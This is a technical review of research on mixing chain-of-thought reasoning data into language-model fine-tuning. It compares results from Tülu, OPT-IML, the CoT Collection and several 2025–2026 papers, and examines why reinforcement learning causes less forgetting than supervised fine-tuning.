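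The larger mixture still scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval than ShareGPT alone. It also contained Flan V2 and other data with short answers, so CoT data may account for only part of that difference. The same mixture raised the BIG-Bench Hard score by 4.0 points at 13B but lowered it by 3.7 points at 65B, from 58.1 to 54.4.

### Reasoning data in the group's later recipes

For Tülu 2, released in November 2023, Ivison and colleagues cut the CoT examples from 100,000 to 50,000 and added more answers from GPT models. When Llama 2 13B was trained on the new mixture instead of the old one, its GSM8K score fell from 53.0 to 46.0, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 67.7% to 78.9%. They attribute the drop in maths to the smaller amount of CoT data. They also changed many other datasets, so measuring the effect of the CoT share requires experiments that vary only that share.

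A year later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used far more reasoning data. About 334,000 of its 939,000 SFT prompts were maths problems, many with step-by-step solutions from GPT-4o. It also added 100,000 real chat requests and about 30,000 examples of constraint-following. The new 8B model scored 76.2 on GSM8K and 72.8 on IFEval, compared with 60.4 and 42.3 for an 8B model trained on the Tülu 2 mixture. The constraint examples covered the same 25 kinds of requirement as IFEval, which probably accounts for much of the IFEval gain. Removing the real chat data lowered most scores slightly and had its clearest effect on AlpacaEval.

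With *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, where the Tülu work began, moved to long CoT and a separate line of "Think" models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B versions shared a first stage of training on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers. The ordinary instruction-following model was then trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. The 2023 mixtures had combined both kinds of data in a single run.

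## How much chain-of-thought data to put in a mixture

In several experiments that varied the share of CoT data more directly than the Tülu mixtures did, a small share brought most of the benefit when the questions were diverse. But training small models on long CoT for maths questions alone left them worse at general tasks than training them on short answers to the same questions. A reasoning model trained further on data without reasoning, however, may stop reasoning.

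### One per cent of reasoning data

In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google included CoT data in the training mixture for Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. Kim and colleagues counted nine tasks with reasoning in their answers and 1,827 without, so CoT made up about 0.5% of tasks. That was too little for reasoning to help the smaller models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 11B Flan-T5 scored 38.6 with CoT and 41.0 when it answered directly. Small models, including Flan-T5, often wrote no reasoning even when prompted with "Let's think step by step", so Kim and colleagues had to force them to write at least eight tokens of reasoning during testing.

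Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, varied the share of reasoning data. They tuned Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT base model on a mixture of about 1,500 tasks. They added 14 reasoning datasets, including the nine that Chung and colleagues had used, at 1%, 2% or 4% of the mixture, and made room by reducing the share of SuperNI, the largest component.

The table shows some of the results. The first number in each cell comes from prompts without solved examples and the second from prompts with five. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

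| Test | No reasoning data | 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2.4 / 22.0 | 31.3 / 32.0 | 30.0 / 31.1 | 30.5 / 30.8 |
| Word analogies | 12.7 / 51.5 | 14.9 / 55.2 | 14.5 / 61.9 | 14.7 / 54.7 |
| Cause and effect | 58.5 / 61.0 | 60.8 / 61.8 | 61.4 / 63.0 | 59.9 / 63.7 |
| Detecting toxic language | 61.5 / 59.3 | 62.3 / 67.7 | 57.1 / 60.8 | 59.4 / 57.7 |
| MMLU | 40.9 / 36.8 | 40.6 / 36.4 | 38.7 / 35.9 | 40.6 / 33.2 |
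| Dialogue | 15.5 / 15.3 | 16.1 / 14.6 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 14.4 / 14.7 |

The reasoning score rose by almost 29 points without solved examples in the prompt, but much of this gain probably comes from a change in answer format. The test consists of GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and the score measures how much the model's text overlaps with a reference answer that includes the reasoning. A model that gives only the correct final answer therefore scores close to zero. The model trained on the original mixture already scored 22.0 when five solved examples showed it what to write.

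On tasks other than reasoning, making chain-of-thought data 1% of the mixture did little harm. Scores on analogies, cause and effect, and toxic language all rose. The summarisation score on a dataset outside the training data fell slightly at 1% (from 19.9 to 18.8), then rose at 4% (to 20.8). MMLU did not improve at 1%, although Iyer and colleagues describe the gains on MMLU, toxic language and dialogue as shrinking above that share. With five examples in the prompt, the MMLU score fell further with each increase in the share.

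Many of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Iyer and colleagues tested only 250 examples per task. In a separate experiment, changing only the cap on how many examples each dataset could supply moved the five-example score on toxic language between 64.0 and 70.0, and the MMLU score between 34.2 and 38.1. They chose 1% reasoning data for their final models. A mixture with 25% or 50% is far outside the range they tried.

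### Reasoning for a thousand tasks

Kim and colleagues increased the number of tasks with reasoning from nine to 1,060 with their CoT Collection. OpenAI's Codex wrote the reasoning, given the correct answers. The table compares BIG-Bench Hard scores after training mostly on direct answers, only on reasoning, or on one and then the other.

| Training of T5 | 3B, CoT | 3B, direct | 11B, CoT | 11B, direct |
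|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan mixture, mostly direct answers | 34.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| CoT Collection only | 38.0 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| Flan mixture, then CoT Collection | 38.4 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 42.6 |

Training only on the reasoning data in the CoT Collection gave higher scores than training on the Flan mixture when models were tested with CoT prompts, but scores about two points lower with direct prompts. The Flan mixture has 15 million examples, about eight times as many as the CoT Collection, so the amount of data may explain some of the two-point gap.

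Training on both gave the best result in three of the four columns. Compared with the starting model, the direct-answer score fell by only 1.0 point at 3B and rose by 1.6 points at 11B. Flan-T5 models of the same sizes lost most of their direct-answer score after training on maths alone, though those results were scored differently.

The averages don't show how much scores changed on some individual tasks. In one task, the model names the shape that a line of drawing code produces. The 11B model's score on this task rose from 12.4 to 22.0 with CoT but fell from 21.2 to 10.4 with direct answers. On film recommendations, both scores rose by more than 12 points.

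The CoT Collection's breadth has limits that matter for instruction-following. Kim and colleagues left out tasks with long outputs, because the reasoning and answer together had to fit into 512 tokens. They also left out sentiment analysis and a few other kinds of task for which Codex wrote short, uninformative reasoning. They scored multiple-choice tasks by the most probable option, which would not penalise a model that had begun adding explanations when users wanted one word.

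### Short answers and long reasoning from one teacher

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran the most controlled of these comparisons, and the first with long CoT. Their teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every training question twice, once with thinking off and once with it on. One question gave a paragraph about a Canadian lottery launched in 1982 and asked whether the lottery was popular in the 1970s. With thinking off, the teacher replied in two sentences that the lottery did not exist yet. With thinking on, it reasoned at length about the dates before giving much the same answer.

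The students were Qwen2.5 base models at five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Boizard and colleagues trained them for one pass over either 1.3 million general questions or 300,000 maths questions. They compared long reasoning with what the teacher writes with thinking off, which for maths still includes steps. The solution to one limit problem had 1,417 characters with thinking off and 11,225 with it on, so "short answers" describes the alternative better than "answers only".

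The 12 main tests fall into four groups, according to whether they cover maths and whether they are multiple-choice. The table shows how many points long reasoning added or removed compared with short answers to the same questions.

| Training questions | Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, no options | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
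| General | Maths, no options | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| General | Maths, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Maths | General, no options | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
| Maths | General, multiple choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Maths | Maths, no options | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | Maths, multiple choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

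Training on long reasoning helped almost everywhere when the training questions were general. When they were maths questions, it lowered scores on general tasks without answer options at every model size, with the drop shrinking from 23.6 points in the smallest model to 1.6 in the largest. The 0.5B model even got worse at maths.

The damage occurred only when training combined long reasoning with a narrow set of maths questions. Models trained on short answers to the same questions held up well, which led Boizard and colleagues to attribute the damage to the reasoning format rather than the questions. But the same format raised general scores when the training questions were general.

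The short-answer baseline is also oddly weak. On general tasks without options, the students trained on short maths answers did better than those trained on short general answers at every size (66.5 against 56.4 at 7B). So part of the large gain from general reasoning data comes from the weak baseline. Against the students trained on short maths answers, the 7B gain falls from 14.0 points to 3.9.

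All of these numbers measure loss or gain against an alternative, and the two kinds of training differ in more than format. Boizard and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, separately for each format. They chose a higher rate for reasoning at every model size, and three times as high at 14B. Separate tuning is fair to both formats if the aim is the best model, but larger steps might themselves make a model forget more.

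### What the general tests measure

Boizard and colleagues call the tests without answer options "open-ended", but these tests don't measure the quality of open-ended answers. In two of the three general ones, SQuAD and CoQA, the answer is a piece of text from a passage. The third, IFEval, tests constraint-following. Because the averages combine IFEval with other tests, they could rise even if constraint-following got worse.

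Three judge models graded the answers by majority vote. For most tests, they ignored the reasoning and compared only the final answer with a reference, which avoids most of the formatting trouble in the Flan-T5 result. For IFEval, the same method is worse than the usual checking program because the judges saw only the end of a long response, so they couldn't count its words or check how it opened.

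Some of the losses in the smallest models may come from unproductive reasoning. The 0.5B model's reasoning was about twice as long for wrong answers as for right ones, and the 14B model's was about 1.5 times as long. When Boizard and colleagues read examples, they found small models following dead ends or restating the problem. Cutting off long reasoning did not help, since it reduced accuracy along with compute.

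### The price of longer answers

The reasoning outputs are 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if the reasoning outputs are ten times as long, training a 1.5B model on them takes about as much compute as training a 15B model on the short answers. A developer with a fixed compute budget could instead train a larger model on short answers.

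Short answers do much better on that comparison. A 7B model trained on short answers reached similar accuracy on general multiple-choice tests to a 3B model trained on reasoning, using a fifth of the training compute. On maths questions without answer options, the 7B short-answer model matched a 1.5B reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much compute to train. The paper is inconsistent about larger models. According to one passage, no reasoning model of any size matched a short-answer model trained with equal compute. According to another, reasoning models did so from 7B upward on tasks without answer options.

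### Past one half

To find out how much reasoning is enough, Boizard and colleagues trained students with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% reasoning examples from the general questions. The students saw either all the short answers before the reasoning examples (sequential training) or both in random order (mixed training).

Sequential training with 25% reasoning data brought most of the gain on maths questions without answer options. The benefit was similar across tests and model sizes, except for the 0.5B and 1.5B models on general multiple-choice tests. Mixed training with 25% to 50% reasoning data also raised maths scores well above those from short answers alone, and the models still wrote short outputs. Above 50%, they switched to long reasoning by default, and their outputs became almost as long as those of models trained on reasoning alone. At 75%, their accuracy was slightly below that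 of sequential training.

A simple calculation shows why a switch might come near one half. Each reasoning example starts with a marker that opens the thinking section, and the short answers do not. Suppose that a share ρ of the examples contains the marker and that nothing in the request reveals which kind of answer will follow. If the model gives the marker probability *p*, the average loss at that position is

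$$L(p) = -\rho \log p - (1-\rho)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* = ρ. A model that always writes its most likely next token will then open a thinking section every time if ρ is above one half and never if ρ is below it. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the share of responses with reasoning rises gradually with ρ. Real requests contain hints, because maths questions look different from others, so the switch need not be at exactly 50%. Boizard and colleagues tested only steps of 25 percentage points, so their results can only place the switch between 50% and 75%.

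The calculation also explains why the order matters. Sequential training ends with only examples that have a thinking section, which pushes *p* towards 1 even if reasoning is only a quarter of all the training data. The calculation does not explain why mixed training improved maths while the outputs stayed short. Some of what the students learned from long reasoning must have carried over to short answers.

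In OPT-IML, by contrast, each reasoning example came with an instruction to reason step by step. A model can learn this cue from few examples, which may be why 1% reasoning data was enough to make OPT write out its reasoning. In the newer experiment, the same request could lead to either a short answer or one with written-out reasoning. Boizard and colleagues suggest that going beyond 50% reasoning data without losing short answers would require explicit control over when the model reasons.

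The share of reasoning data also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If reasoning outputs are 5 to 20 times as long as other outputs, reasoning examples that make up 25% of a mixture contain 63% to 87% of its output tokens. Reasoning would then be most of the output the model trains on, even in these mixtures described as having little of it. This makes the 25% hard to compare with Flan's 0.5% of tasks or OPT-IML's 1% of the mixture.

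Good evidence therefore supports mixing as a remedy when the questions are varied. Boizard and colleagues repeated their main findings with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and Gemma 3 students, again on general questions. They did not vary the share of reasoning in the maths data, where the losses occurred, so we don't know whether 25% reasoning would have prevented the 1.5B model's 12.5-point loss on general tasks.

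### When the training data has no reasoning

Examples without thinking sections should teach a model not to open one, if examples with them teach it to do so. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied a version of this effect before long CoT was common. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, questions about everyday situations, or GSM8K, and then asked for step-by-step reasoning. All three became less accurate on GSM8K. Accuracy generally fell more for Llama than for GPT-4, and the trained Llama often wrote poor reasoning.

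The medical and everyday answers had no reasoning steps, but the GSM8K answers did, because training on answers without steps had not raised the GSM8K score. The experiment therefore measures the effect of narrow training in general, with and without steps. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task, but the models differed in more than size. They trained a compressed version of Llama by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and the GPT models through OpenAI's service.

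They also tested whether the written reasoning still determined the answer. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps probably didn't affect it. In another test, they replaced the later steps with filler. After training on data that needs little or no reasoning, small models tended to depend less on their written steps. Accuracy scores would not detect this change, because the final answer can be right either way.

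### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

The loss is easier to see in models built to write long CoT. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) trained four open reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for three passes over a set of chemistry questions. Each target was a short worked solution, with an explanation and then the answer but no thinking section, so the training replaced one kind of CoT with another.

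At regular intervals, Twist and colleagues measured accuracy and the valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty thinking section. Each test used 256 questions, and the results are averages over two training runs.

On chemistry, the valid reasoning rates of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B fell to 0% while their accuracy kept improving, ending at 50% to 57%. A developer who looked only at chemistry accuracy would have missed the decline in valid reasoning.

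The damage appeared on GSM8K, which the training had not touched. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B reasoned validly in only 60% of its responses, and its accuracy fell to 80%. Among the responses with valid reasoning, accuracy was 98%. It follows that only about half of the other responses were correct:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60 \times 0.98}{0.40} \approx 0.53$$

Twist and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model can still reason well but does so less often. The results are consistent with that interpretation but don't prove it, since the model may have kept reasoning mainly on the easier questions.

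When training data has no reasoning, the developer can put an empty thinking section before each answer or leave the section out, and this choice could strongly affect whether a model kept reasoning. Qwen3-8B uses the empty section by default but kept its reasoning better without it. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ended with a valid reasoning rate of 58% on GSM8K without the empty section, compared with 100% with it. Nemotron-7B kept reasoning on GSM8K in either format, so a model that stops reasoning on the trained task may still reason on others.

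### Remedies for lost reasoning

The cheapest remedy changes the training loss. An empty thinking section adds terms to the loss that reward the model for closing the section as soon as it opens. Loss masking removes those terms:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *m* is 0 for tokens in the empty section and 1 for tokens in the answer. The model still learns the answers but isn't directly trained to skip the reasoning. Twist and colleagues tried one version that masked only the empty section and another that also masked the request. They compared both with distillation, in which GPT-5-mini wrote a thinking section for every chemistry question.

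All three remedies kept the valid reasoning rate high on GSM8K and a coding test for both Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. Qwen3-8B learned chemistry better with distillation (at most 55%) than with masking (at most 44% to 47%), while Nemotron-7B learned it better with masking (51% to 56%) than with distillation (49%).

Results for the other two models were less encouraging. The table shows each model's final valid reasoning rate (%) on the test where its problems were clearest.

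| Training | Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking section (default) | 0 | 45 |
| Empty section | 71 | 80 |
| Empty section masked | 62 | 69 |
| Empty section and request masked | 54 | 53 |
| Distillation from GPT-5-mini | almost 100 | 22 |

For both of these models, adding an empty section and training on it kept more valid reasoning than either kind of masking did. Twist and colleagues present masking as a clear improvement on ordinary training, which is true if ordinary training means each model's default format.

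Distillation worked best for Llama-R1-8B and worst for Olmo-3-7B, although every example in that training had reasoning. Olmo had a different problem. It mostly began to reason but did not complete the section properly, and on GSM8K this usually happened before it reached the length limit. If a model fails this way, more CoT data cannot be a general fix. The results of Boizard and colleagues would suggest, as a remedy, including thinking sections in only some of the chemistry answers, but Twist and colleagues did not try such a mixture.

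Developers can also merge two versions of a model after training by blending their parameters. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) examines merging as a way to adapt reasoning models to new tasks. In its experiments, models that lost their reasoning also lost ability, but the length of the reasoning did not seem to matter. On summarising, Olmo 3's average reasoning length fell from 1,923 to 1,137 tokens as the merge ratio changed, while its score rose from 89.0 to 92.4 and every response still contained reasoning. This is only a correlation, because merging and further training changed several things at once, but it does suggest that developers should first check whether a model still reasons and worry less about how long its reasoning is.

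## Maths training tested on tasks outside maths

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of one model on the same 47,000 maths questions, one with SFT on another model's reasoning and the other with RL. The IFEval score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT but was 70.0 after RL. Both copies became much better at maths. Later experiments suggest that RL does less damage mainly because the model learns from its own current outputs. RL on maths can still have side effects, such as making a model more likely to invent tools it does not have.

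### Tests of public models

Before this experiment, Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models, most of them from other developers, on twelve tests in three groups.

| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning), HeadQA (medical exams) |
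| Non-reasoning | IFEval, CoQA (conversations about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), HaluEval (spotting made-up content) |

IFEval is the only one that measures constraint-following, and none of them measures open-ended answer quality.

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first take the relative change on each test and average it within a group *g* of tests:

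$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{s_i} - 1\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tests in the group, *s* is the model's starting score on a test, and *a* is its score after reasoning training. The index for non-reasoning tasks divides that group's average by the average for maths:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{non}}}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means the other tasks improved along with maths, and a negative index means they got worse. Here is the calculation for the SFT model in the opening example.

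| Test | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | +300% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | +298% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | +41% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | −10% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | −83% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | −44% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | −39% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | −94% |

The maths tests average +157.05% and the non-reasoning tests −64.75%, so

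$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{-0.6475}{1.5705} \approx -41.2$$

All nine SFT models in the published comparison had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, and five of the six RL models had a positive one.

### What the ratio hides

Because the index divides by the maths gain, it can make a smaller loss look worse when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues also trained a second SFT version, on solutions that the teacher wrote with thinking off. It lost less on non-reasoning tasks than the first version (45% against 65%), but its maths scores rose by only 18% on average. Its index is therefore −250.2, about six times as bad as the first version's −41.2.

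A large maths gain can make a loss on other tasks look smaller in the published index. LIMO-32B, an SFT model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, have almost the same index, −6.7 and −6.8, but on IFEval LIMO fell by 3.2 points and DAPO by 24.0, from 83.8 to 59.8. DAPO's loss looks small in the index because its maths scores rose nearly fivefold on average.

Very low starting scores also distort the index. A 1.5-billion-parameter RL model has the best non-reasoning index in the comparison, +104.5, almost entirely because its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1. Its IFEval score fell. The model also scored zero on both AIME tests before training. Including those tests would mean dividing by zero, and the published figure matches a calculation that leaves them out.

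The SFT and RL methods also can't be compared fairly here because the models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models began as base models, which had less instruction-following ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B (SFT) and SimpleRL-7B (RL) ended with nearly equal IFEval scores, 47.7 and 48.4, but OpenThinker2 had started at 80.0 and SimpleRL at 47.4, so only OpenThinker2's score fell.

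### One model, the same questions, two methods

Huan and colleagues started their controlled experiment from Qwen3-14B-Base. For SFT, they generated solutions with Qwen3-32B, with thinking on for one version and off for the other, and kept only those with the right final answer. For RL, the model made 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for a correct answer.

| Test | Before | SFT, teacher thinking | SFT, teacher not thinking | RL |
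|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning, average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as RL's average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

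RL did better than either kind of SFT in every group. Its average gain on non-reasoning tasks comes mostly from CoQA, which accounts for 88% of the relative improvement. RL preserved constraint-following but did not clearly improve it, since the IFEval score rose by only 0.8 points.

The two SFT columns help separate the effect of long reasoning from that of SFT on maths. IFEval scores fell by almost the same amount with and without the teacher's thinking, so long CoT was not necessary for that loss. MC-TACO scores fell sharply only when the thinking was included.

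Some of the loss probably comes from how the tests score written-out reasoning. A model that guessed whether content was made up should get about half of HaluEval right, so 2.3% suggests that most answers were in an unusable form. The released Qwen3-14B, which had much broader training, shows a similar pattern. It scored 42.9 on IFEval and 5.5 on HaluEval with thinking on, compared with 90.5 and 70.7 with thinking off. This explanation fits the SFT model with the thinking teacher better than the other SFT model, whose training solutions had no thinking section.

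Besides the source of the text, the two methods differed in learning rate, which was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL, and the RL model generated many attempts at each question. The length of training also matters. Ren and colleagues reproduced the poor transfer with equally short SFT but got a different outcome when they trained for longer.

Adding other subjects to the training data does not seem to protect a model from this loss. Huan and colleagues trained a second pair of models on 232,000 questions that also covered subjects such as chemistry and business. SFT lowered the IFEval score of Qwen3-14B-Base to 31.7, while the RL version scored 72.0. However, the RL version fell from 67.7 to 51.2 on MC-TACO and from 10.0 to 4.8 on CoQA. The paper reports a non-reasoning index of +38.9 for the RL version, but the index calculated from the published scores is about −6.5.

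### How far each method moved the model

Huan and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after training, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce these lists to two coordinates per layer. Averaging over the *L* layers gives a centre **z** for each version of the model, and the shift is the distance between the centres:

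$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{z}_i, \qquad d = \lVert \mathbf{z}^{\text{after}} - \mathbf{z}^{\text{before}} \rVert$$

| Model | Shift on maths | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, teacher thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, teacher not thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

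RL shifted the representations least, and Huan and colleagues think this explains why it transferred better. The last two columns give this explanation little support. On non-reasoning prompts, RL and SFT with the thinking teacher shifted the model almost equally far, yet their scores differ by 32 points. The released Qwen3-14B with thinking off shifted further than any of them (129.8) and had the best non-reasoning average, about 70, so a large shift can accompany useful learning as well as damage.

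The differences in word choice are clearer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here measures how much the model's next-token probabilities changed with training. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.283 for SFT with the non-thinking teacher and 0.019 for RL. Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write responses and checked how highly the original model ranked each token. The average token was 10.6 places lower in the original model's ranking after SFT and 0.98 places lower after RL.

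One prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets and required the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The SFT model with the thinking teacher broke this rule by opening with "Okay, so I need to write an email". It then repeated itself for thousands of tokens and never produced the email. In that response, 158 tokens had changed rank, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm". The RL model's response had only 14 such tokens and included a usable email, but it repeated a sentence that it should have left out, and the email as printed has no title in angle brackets.

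### Why a model's own outputs may disturb less

The difference starts with the tokens each method trains on. In SFT, the student is trained to predict each next token in the teacher's text, and the tokens it gives a low probability change it most. If the teacher starts an answer with "Hmm" and the student gives that word a probability of 0.001, training pushes the student strongly towards "Hmm", whether or not starting that way helps solve the problem.

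In RL, the student model writes the text it is trained on. An opening with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, so RL rarely trains on it. Training mostly raises or lowers the probability of answers that the student already writes. The same parameters also produce emails and summaries, so these smaller, more selective changes should disturb those tasks less.

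Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, make this more precise. When RL includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so if the starting model was five times as likely to give a plain correct solution as a rambling correct one, the trained model is too. SFT instead trains the model towards the teacher's ratio, which could favour the rambling solution. Huan and colleagues switched the penalty off, so for their experiment the formula is only a guide to what a model tends to preserve when it learns from its own attempts.

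There is a standard argument for expecting the opposite, that RL would forget more than SFT. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something in the target distribution. RL with the penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, which lets a model settle on one kind of good answer and drop others.

Chen and colleagues tested this argument with a simulation in which one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one. After learning the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under SFT and 0.70 under RL, as the standard argument predicts. When the model had two curves, one already covering the old knowledge, RL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one mostly intact, while SFT moved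 probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from the spare curve. A language model that already does many tasks is more like the two-curve model, though the simulation assumes the separation that protects the old knowledge.

### Tests on real models

Chen and colleagues then trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were MMLU questions, constraint-following prompts like those in IFEval, and Countdown, an arithmetic game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, the teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, which included MATH and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

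| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Countdown is the closest of these tasks to maths training, and models are prompted to think before answering. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, and Qwen's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. With RL instead, Llama's was 42.0% and Qwen's was 34.6%. As with Flan-T5, scores this close to zero may reflect unusable answers more than lost ability.

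Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference to how well RL protected the other tasks, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL method that does not compare attempts within a group, learned less than those trained with the standard method but also forgot little.

A model trained on its own outputs could still forget other tasks if those outputs were out of date. Chen and colleagues used SFT to train models on correct answers collected from the starting model. With MMLU as the training task, this lowered the 1B Llama's average on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for SFT on the teacher's answers and 0.3 for RL. REINFORCE also learns only from correct attempts when wrong ones earn zero, so it differs from this kind of SFT mainly in that its attempts come from the current model. When Chen and colleagues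 generated new SFT answers at the start of each pass over the data, the model forgot little or nothing.

This result complicates the explanation based on unlikely tokens, because the starting model's own answers should contain few of them. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set changes the model more than necessary. But the size of the change doesn't fully explain forgetting either, since KL divergence from the starting model correlated only moderately with forgetting across the experiments (0.52).

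SFT can also match RL on general reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* describes training Qwen2.5-7B on maths and testing it on 12 other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse than RL. In that setup, answers from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. SFT matched RL when it was given about 138,000 examples, as many as RL had used, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers. It did better than RL when 10% of the examples came from Qwen3-14B.

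Other comparisons of SFT and RL are mixed. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that neither is clearly better for transfer between tasks in models that process images and text. According to *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), SFT first improves reasoning on unfamiliar tasks and then erodes it, and later RL mainly restores what was lost. The evidence favours fresh, self-generated data, rather than RL itself, as the main protection against such losses.

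### Short and long solutions to maths problems

The form of the solutions also matters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, first trained Mistral-7B on short maths solutions mixed with an equal number of general conversations. They added the conversations because models that finished their training on hundreds of thousands of maths examples could no longer understand other instructions. They compared the result with the same model trained on conversations alone, so the loss is relative to that model.

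Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.7% to 72.4%. Scores fell on six of the eight general reasoning tests and rose on two (the text gives seven declines, but the published scores show six). The losses were small. The average change over all eight tests was −1.2 points, and the largest loss was 2.9 points, on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

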